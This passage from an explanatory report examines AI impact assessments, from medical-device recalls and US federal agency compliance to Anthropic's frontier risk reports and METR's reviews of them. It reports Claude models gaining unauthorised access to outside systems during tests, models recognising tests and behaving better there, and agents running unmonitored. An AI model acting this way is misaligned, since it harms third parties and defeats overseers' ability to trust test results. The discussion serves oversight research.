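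Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 (16.7%), from a different sample. One likely obstacle is that manufacturers must foresee their changes when they apply. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative devices often can't. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, but it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

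The benefits office could write a small plan of this kind into its contract. The plan might let the company retrain the model once a year on new files with the same inputs, provided that it gives a month's notice and the new version passes the original false-flag test for every group. The plan should also require a new seeded test, since a retrained model can make mistakes that are harder to catch. A new data source or a different kind of model would fall outside the plan and go back to the accepting official.

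### Recalls and switching off

Some of the best data on what goes wrong after approval also come from medical devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, much like an approval with an end date.

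*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which (4.8%) had been recalled by their manufacturers. Half of these recalls came more than 458 days after approval, so a single review at the end of the first year would be too early to catch many problems. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices (39%) with reports of problems in use, such as staff not using the software as the manufacturer expected, compared with 3.6% of the rest. After adjustment for other factors, the risk was about 3.3 times as high, but the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7. A recall may also prompt people to report problems, so the reports weren't necessarily an early warning.

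These low recall rates don't show that few devices get worse. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after approval, points out that a gradual decline in performance isn't a reportable event, so FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it. The benefits office will also miss gradual decline if it records only crashes and complaints.

Recalls can also go unresolved for years. Of the 182 recalls in the study by Lee and colleagues, 108 were still unresolved when it ended, 20 of them after more than three years. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends setting rules in advance for stopping a system or returning to an earlier version. For the benefits office, the first rule is that the duty manager can switch off the model's flags without asking anyone. Payments continue for everyone whose file is still in the queue, and caseworkers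 go back to the old way of picking files. They should rehearse it once a year so that staff still know how to do it.

Switching off the model doesn't help people who have already lost money. If caseworkers upheld 25% of false flags from 1 March to mid-May, they suspended payments to about 158 people, some 58 of them wrongly. Rechecking all 158 files would take about 53 hours. During that work, the office should restore payments to anyone whose file leaves a doubt. It should keep the model's logs until the last appeal is over, even if it never uses the model again. Before the office restarts the model, the official needs to sign a new approval based on a test of whatever the company or the office has fixed. If nobody has produced that evidence by a deadline set at the shutdown, the office should end the contract and retire the model.

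## Frontier models with open-ended uses

The benefits office can retire its model and go back to its old way of working because the model does one job in one place. A *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, has many uses. The language model behind the office's proposed assistant might also write software for a bank, answer a student's chemistry questions and help its developer build the next model. An ordinary impact assessment starts from a complete list of uses, which nobody can write for a frontier model.

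Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and address narrower systems. They add that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for frontier models, whose abilities depend on their instructions, tools and the systems around them. The developer also can't inspect every deployer. For example, it can't measure q, the share of false flags that caseworkers wrongly uphold, in a benefits office it doesn't know about.

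Developers worry most that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, or that a *misaligned* model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, will act to escape human control. These harms also differ from wrongful suspensions in that nobody can estimate their rate by counting them. Suppose we would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a developer's models cause a catastrophe. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, with the same models in the same conditions throughout. Developers replace their models every few months, so they have to rely on indirect evidence about what a model can do, how it behaves and whether the safeguards around it work.

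### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger precautions. The developer picks a threat, works out which abilities a model would need to make that threat serious, and tests for them. If the model is below the threshold, the developer treats the risk as acceptable with its existing safeguards.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, out of concern that models could start improving their successors faster than people can make them safe. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company thinks this may become a problem at "a doubling of the pace of progress" from the rate before AI began to help. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not reached that point but was less confident about this than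 before.

Critics object that capability thresholds are only an indirect measure of risk. A capability test measures what a model could do, but the risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want to do with it and what would stop them. A model just below the threshold that millions of people can use without safeguards may be more dangerous than one well above it that twenty researchers use on an isolated computer.

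Safety margins are often missing too. An engineer who needs a bridge to carry 40 tonnes designs it to carry considerably more, because the steel may be weak and the lorries may be overloaded. Capability estimates are much rougher than that, and they also go out of date. Suppose AI currently makes a developer's research 1.5 times as fast, this factor grows by 10% a month, and the next assessment is four months away. By then the factor will be about 2.2, and the developer will have passed a threshold of 2 without noticing. To stay below 2 until the next assessment, the factor today would have to be under

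2 ÷ 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.37

and that leaves no allowance for error in the estimate itself.

Developers also seldom add up separate risks. Suppose five companies each examine three threats and accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year from each threat. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.5% a year and 14% over a decade. Each company could truthfully say that every risk it examined was small, but no company is responsible for the combined risk, just as nobody was responsible for the total when a claimant dealt with five agencies at once.

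### Why developers work this way

Thresholds are useful because a developer can test a model's capabilities before release, but can't wait to see how often a catastrophe happens before choosing safeguards. Any probability the developer gave for an unprecedented event would be largely guesswork, and a precise-looking guess could mislead the official who accepts the risk more than a plain statement of what the model can do.

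Developers also give broader reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company raises standards across the industry by showing that it can build the technology responsibly. He argues that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. In a reply to a critic, as summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also defends changes to Anthropic's safety policy as necessary for flexibility. One change dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk.

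Flexibility is reasonable when the science changes every few months, and a company that committed to a badly designed test in 2024 might now be wasting effort on it. But flexibility weakens the main advantage of a threshold, which is that someone set it before seeing the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. The new thresholds may be better, but an outsider would need to compare the old wording, the new wording and the test results to rule out that the company changed a threshold because a model was about to cross it.

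The race-to-the-top argument, if right, gives a careful company a reason to keep building frontier models, but it doesn't make the remaining risk small. It also relies on the company's own view of how much good it does by continuing to compete.

### Risk reports and safety cases

A developer's *risk report* sets out how much danger the company thinks its models pose and why. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote an early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations. They concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". They described the existing level of risk and didn't present the report as a safety case.

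A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. Unlike a risk report, which can conclude that the danger is unacceptable, a safety case by definition argues that the system is safe enough.

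Feakins and colleagues think frontier developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In aerospace, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the aircraft is retired. Their argument that an engine is safe rests on decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of it. Safety cases for frontier models mostly begin once the model exists, and in effect argue that it is safe because the developer looked for problems and didn't find them. One published example lists evidence under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The risk is that companies use safety cases to justify whatever they were going to do anyway, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

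This criticism matters more now that companies use their best models privately. By August, Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model the company calls Model 2, including to write software and generate training data. A safety case written for a public release would have come too late to cover this use. Anthropic does describe a review before internal use, so it is at least aware of the problem.

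The part of its 186-page August report on misalignment relies on eight claims, restated more plainly in the table. *Pervasive* misalignment affects a model's behaviour generally, and *context-dependent* misalignment appears only in some situations.

| | Anthropic's claim | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly | Capability |
| 2 | The misalignment we know of should do little harm | Behaviour |
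| 3 | Severe pervasive misalignment that we have missed is very unlikely | Behaviour |
| 4 | Severe context-dependent misalignment that we have missed should do little harm | Behaviour |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment | Safeguards |
| 7 | We have considered enough of the ways things could go wrong | Completeness |
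| 8 | The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Behaviour |

Setting the argument out like this lets a reviewer reject the fifth claim and see what is left. It also shows how the claims support each other. Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" in the third claim with four weaker claims. Two of these, based on experience with earlier models and on the alignment tests, use the term "unlikely". The other two, based on experiments with deliberately bad training and on a review of how the company trained these models, use only "somewhat unlikely". Four weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. For instance, if a model could hide its aims in tests, both the reassuring record of earlier models and the new results might be wrong.

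### METR's October review

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "very low" in its February report and raised the rating to "low" in its August report. SiliconANGLE attributes the change to recent incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion.

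METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on the training meant to give the models good aims. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

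Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points to a worrying incident described in the public version itself, in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. This one lapse is a reason to doubt claims five and six, though it doesn't show that the safeguards usually fail.

METR had previously agreed with Anthropic for its own reasons. In its review of the 2025 pilot report, METR (2025) relied partly on the model's limited capabilities. When it reviewed a later report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found several supporting claims weak and relied on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Such evidence isn't available for a model like Model 2, which only the company's staff had used.

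The clearest case is METR's review in May of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said that the model couldn't do their work, up to about 17% of staff could have thought otherwise. METR also criticised how Anthropic had framed the questions, and found that it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research.

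### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its grounds

This is consistent. If a pupil makes two mistakes in a sum that cancel out, the teacher can mark the answer right and the working wrong. In a risk assessment the working matters a great deal, because the developer will use it again for the next model.

Let M mean that a model is dangerously misaligned, C that it is capable of causing a catastrophe, and F that the safeguards fail to stop it. As a simplification,

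P(catastrophe) = P(M) × P(C | M) × P(F | M, C)

The product is small if any one of the three factors is small. In the table, a developer and a reviewer agree that the current model is safe but disagree about why. The numbers are invented, and neither set is Anthropic's or METR's.

| | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, current model | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
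| Reviewer, current model | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Developer, next model | 1% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Reviewer, next model | 20% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 20 |

The developer and the reviewer agree exactly about the current model. When the next one is much more capable, the developer's estimate rises fivefold and the reviewer's five hundredfold. An accepting official whose file records only "risk low, reviewer agrees" would not know to expect this. The file should record that the reviewer's agreement depends on limited capability, so that it lapses when a more capable model arrives, like any other evidence tied to a part that has changed.

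Anthropic could fairly reply that better access might reduce METR's doubts about the alignment evidence, since METR saw one document and not the research behind it. But more access might also increase those doubts, as it did when METR saw the examples missing from the public version.

Capability, the factor METR relied on, is also the one changing fastest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"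 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had now met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models more than what it had seen in current ones. The August report, three months earlier, had said that the threshold had not been met. A reversal like this is roughly what one would expect when a threshold has no margin.

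### Models that recognise tests

If evidence about capability stops being reassuring, developers will have to rely more on evidence about how their models behave. Most of that comes from tests that give a model a chance to do something harmful and record whether it does. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is in such a test. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is weak evidence about what it does elsewhere, just as a driver who slows down on seeing a police car shows the officer little about how they drive on an empty road. This problem can arise even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, since it may have learned in training to behave carefully in certain kinds of situation.

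As with any other fault, a clean report from testers who catch 90% of misaligned models and wrongly accuse 10% of sound ones cuts the odds of misalignment to a ninth. Now suppose a misaligned model recognises 80% of tests and behaves like a sound one in those. The testers' chance of catching it falls to

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

and a clean report only cuts the odds to (1 − 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 82% of what they were.

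Running more tests may not help, because if the same clue lets a model recognize all of them, a thousand clean results are little better evidence than one. Better scores are also hard to interpret, since a model that behaves better in this year's tests may have improved or may have become better at spotting them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training made models safer or taught them to game published alignment benchmarks. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

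Confusion between tests and reality can also directly cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. It later searched roughly 481 million records, including those of other tests and of training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these for closer reading, and Anthropic found no other incidents as serious.

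Developers can partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests by examining records of the models' ordinary work. These records are limited as evidence about catastrophes, because they show a harmful act only after a model has done it.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

Anthropic found the fourth incident while putting together records to share with METR. So outside review can be useful before the reviewer has read anything, because the company has to get its evidence in order. How much more it achieves depends on what the reviewers can see and what they can tell the public.

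Access improved quickly in 2026. Early in the year, METR ran a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual assessment of a single model at public release, which seems right given how much happens before release.

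On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports for a Japanese news site that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and that they have company computers and desks. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

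| Arrangement | What the assessors see | What the company can do to their report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part; Anthropic did neither |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact anything non-public; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Nearly what the company's own risk team sees | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
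| Four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever each one's agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic's other outside evaluators see less than the six METR staff and have more limited rights to publish. The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is hardly an independent check on whether Claude is trustworthy.

Assessors who are given more access may be able to publish less of what they see. METR saw far more for its November assessment than it had in October, and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a decent reason, particularly if one thinks faster progress is part of the danger. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions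 existed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Cotra argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could disagree with the assessors, and everyone could see which assessors were good.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. As Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the comparison makes the current arrangement look better than it is. Gyges writes that METR has too few staff and that, by METR's own account, some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant that close to a client would have to give up the audit. Anthropic could also take away any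 authority METR has over it.

METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, and preparing for its review revealed a fourth break-in, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. But METR relies on Anthropic for access, whereas a bank examiner has access by law. An assessor who needs the company's permission to return has some reason to be lenient, and readers can't easily judge whether the assessor was lenient when the company has redacted most of the important evidence.

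## Whether impact assessments change what is deployed

Even an independent assessment achieves little unless it leads someone to withdraw, delay or change a system. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from governments, because companies rarely publish lists of the AI systems they use.

### The April 2026 deadline in the United States

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply M-25-21's minimum practices to their high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline and checked their answers against their public inventories of AI uses. The table draws on its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

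| Agency | What it did | What remained open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor | Paused or stopped every use that fell short | Nothing, according to the department |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | The reasons for the four changes |
| State | Retired one use that had been in a pilot | No information on appeals for the other two |
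| NASA | Kept its only high-impact use | Independent review and monitoring plan unfinished |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Some requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses | No duties left for either |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update | Everything |

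The four uses at Veterans Affairs are the best evidence that the deadline took systems out of service. The department has 367 AI systems (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*), and the four make up about 4% of the 94 that were high-impact and in use. But they could be ordinary turnover, since about 9% of the 3,600 uses in the government's consolidated inventory for 2025 had already been retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Any of the four that went back to pre-deployment may also return.

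NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. Under the memorandum, NASA should have finished the review, obtained a waiver or switched the system off. The Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos, although it labels that tool as not high-impact.

### Leaving the high-impact category

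An agency can also meet the deadline by deciding that a use isn't high-impact, which removes the duty to assess it. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. The relabelling was probably correct, since the output of a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone.

Across the government, about 430 uses (12%) are high-impact. Agencies listed another 110 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, so they ruled out about a fifth of the candidates. Homeland Security ruled out nearly half of its own. In January it had 51 active high-impact uses and had ruled out 46 more, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 is ELITE, which extracts addresses from records to help immigration officers find people. The department argues that addresses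 alone aren't the principal basis for any decision. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* objects that the tool helps officers choose which neighbourhoods to raid.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, applied similar reasoning to hiring. It advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact (Alder 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). OPM reasons that a decision has its own justification if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls Homeland Security's version of this argument a fallacy.

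OPM's argument holds if officials review the work independently, which the benefits office could find out only by running seeded tests. An agency that assumes its human check works can avoid the assessment that would have tested it.

The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, but in September its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The agency's inventory also omitted a pilot it was running to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency accepted all six recommendations. Some AI uses at the IRS still had no risk assessment that month, according to Cohn.

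Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists three high-impact uses that the department had retired. One was the Hurricane Score, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to evade officers. Another was a résumé-screening tool that ICE had deployed only in January. The department gave no reasons for retiring them. The deadline may have prompted it, but ICE's hiring was also under public scrutiny at the time.

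Other changes reduced what the public could see. A licence-plate tool had been in operation since September 2025. The department moved it back to pilot status and deleted the entries on its safeguards, all of which were marked "in-progress". It also downgraded an identity app for travellers without explanation and erased safeguard entries that staff had completed.

More recently, the department updated its AI policy to let the chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including bans on particular uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department has missed even the administration's minimal standards. GAO had found in February that the inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes'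 *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Both could be right, because an entry can be complete and still uninformative. The entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to identify people from their faces, now states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gives no results. ICE had been using the app for eight months when the January inventory listed its impact assessment as unfinished.

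The lists are incomplete. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found that the department had left 66 uses out of public reporting without a formal justification. Lawfare describes court-released records showing that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when only 23 were public. If an agency dropped an unlisted tool after an assessment, people outside the agency would not know.

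### Canada's assessments and register

Canada has required assessments since 2019. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* counted 22 published assessments in 2024, nearly half from the immigration department. The officials who oversee the process told Kaye that quality had improved, particularly when lawyers and subject specialists worked on an assessment alongside technical staff. Their opinion is plausible, but they have a stake in the process.

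The evidence that outsiders use the assessments is firmer. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, found that the department had published an analysis by gender and age along with one assessment. Lawyers had asked for such documents before with little success. This one helped them learn that travel history and country of origin affected how a tool sorted applicants. Kaye doesn't report that the assessment changed the tool.

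In November 2025 Canada published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal organisations. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) coded every entry and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use and 21% used personal information, while 24% of entries didn't specify the data. Entries rarely described how staff were trained or how they should handle uncertain results. Das and colleagues infer from this that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" and risks turning accountability into a performance. The counts are useful, but the inference goes well beyond them. The researchers acknowledge that they studied descriptions and not the systems, and a department could train its staff well without mentioning it in the register.

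The ratio of 22 assessments to 409 registered systems, about one in twenty, does not show how often departments assess the systems that require it. The two counts come from different years, 44% of the registered systems were still in development, and only systems that make or support administrative decisions need an assessment. To find the actual share, someone would have to identify the registered systems that need an assessment and look for an assessment of each.

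### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The fullest account of a system that a government assessed and then dropped is of Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated it using code and results that the city released. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the narrative account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the analysis.

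The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening, in which a caseworker decides which welfare applications to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, catch more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

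The developers designed the model carefully. They chose a type that people can interpret, gave it 15 inputs, left out gender and nationality, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, among others. The entry mentions residual risks but doesn't describe them.

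The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advise the city, did not. Its comments led the developers to drop several inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment. The council argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

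For its bias tests, the city chose the standard that the model should wrongly flag an equal share of all the people in each group. The original model did badly by this standard.

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
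| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By Amsterdam's measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch applicants. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so a city equalising the share of wrong flags would have tried to correct a bias against Dutch applicants instead. Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

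The developers then gave some training files more weight and others less, which nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. The same change widened a gap the city hadn't examined, between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

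In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants now fared worse than others. The extra flags probably came from the training data, where more than half of the files were labelled as needing investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have fixed the number of flags but not the bias.

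Some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women. A gap at least that wide would occur about one time in six even if the model treated men and women equally. The two accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed every application in addition to the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two.

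Staff wanted another 12 months to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot instead. He later said he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city stopped Smart Check after results from real applications reached an official who was able and willing to say no. Neither the written assessments nor the people it would affect had stopped it. The team had also known since the first bias tests that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. A recent national scandal, in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, must have made it easier to refuse. The case is therefore better evidence for measuring outcomes than for describing plans.

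It is less clear whether claimants benefited. The city went back to having caseworkers do the screening, even though it had measured bias in their decisions. By mid-2025 it had postponed a promised report on that bias several times.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023 New York City has barred employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

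The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or be ignoring the law. It might also have dropped a tool after a bad audit, as the law's supporters would hope, but an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance".

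Nearly all the published audits gave *impact ratios* above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. The high ratios may mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results published nothing. The law doesn't itself require an employer to abandon a tool that does badly.

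Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations.

### Fifty years of environmental assessment

Environmental assessment has a much longer record. A 1970 US law requires agencies to study the damage a project may do but not to prevent it. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The law therefore allows an agency to build a dam that it predicts will wipe out a fishery, as long as its study is adequate.

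Matthew Cashmore and colleagues (2004) reviewed research on the effects of environmental assessments. They concluded that assessments had limited influence on whether projects got permission and how developers designed them, mainly because the assessments weren't well integrated into those decisions. They suggested, only as a hypothesis, that assessments might also have broader effects.

Serge Taylor (1984) found a more encouraging pattern at the US Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, where environmental specialists gained influence because outside groups could challenge a poor impact statement in court. The specialists' information and the outsiders' threat of a lawsuit achieved more together than either could have alone. The threat seems to matter more than the lawsuits themselves, since John Ruple and Kayla Race (2020) estimated that only about one in 450 decisions under the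 law is litigated. M-25-21 gives outsiders no right to sue, so a reviewer inside a federal agency who criticises an AI system lacks that support.

Assessment can also be slow. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Delays that long can stop harmful projects, but they can also hold up beneficial ones such as wind farms.

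### The charge of box-ticking

Critics call impact assessments paperwork written by people who want approval, and a good deal of evidence supports them. The organisation that wants the system usually employs the assessment's author and often decides whether an assessment is needed at all. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a face-recognition app on the public for months before finishing the assessment.

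The best defense of the form is that it leaves a record other people can use. The public knows that NASA's review is missing because the inventory had a field for it. Journalists had the January version to compare, so they could see that Homeland Security had deleted its safeguard entries. Tao learned how a tool sorted his clients' applications. A few systems also went out of service around the deadline.

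That reply is persuasive about transparency but weaker about deployment. A record changes a decision only if someone with the power to act reads it, as Groot Wassink did in Amsterdam and as courts do with environmental statements. Agencies can also publish less. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, noticed that Veterans Affairs gave less detail about managing risks in its 2025 inventory than in its 2024 inventory.

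### What comparison would show an effect

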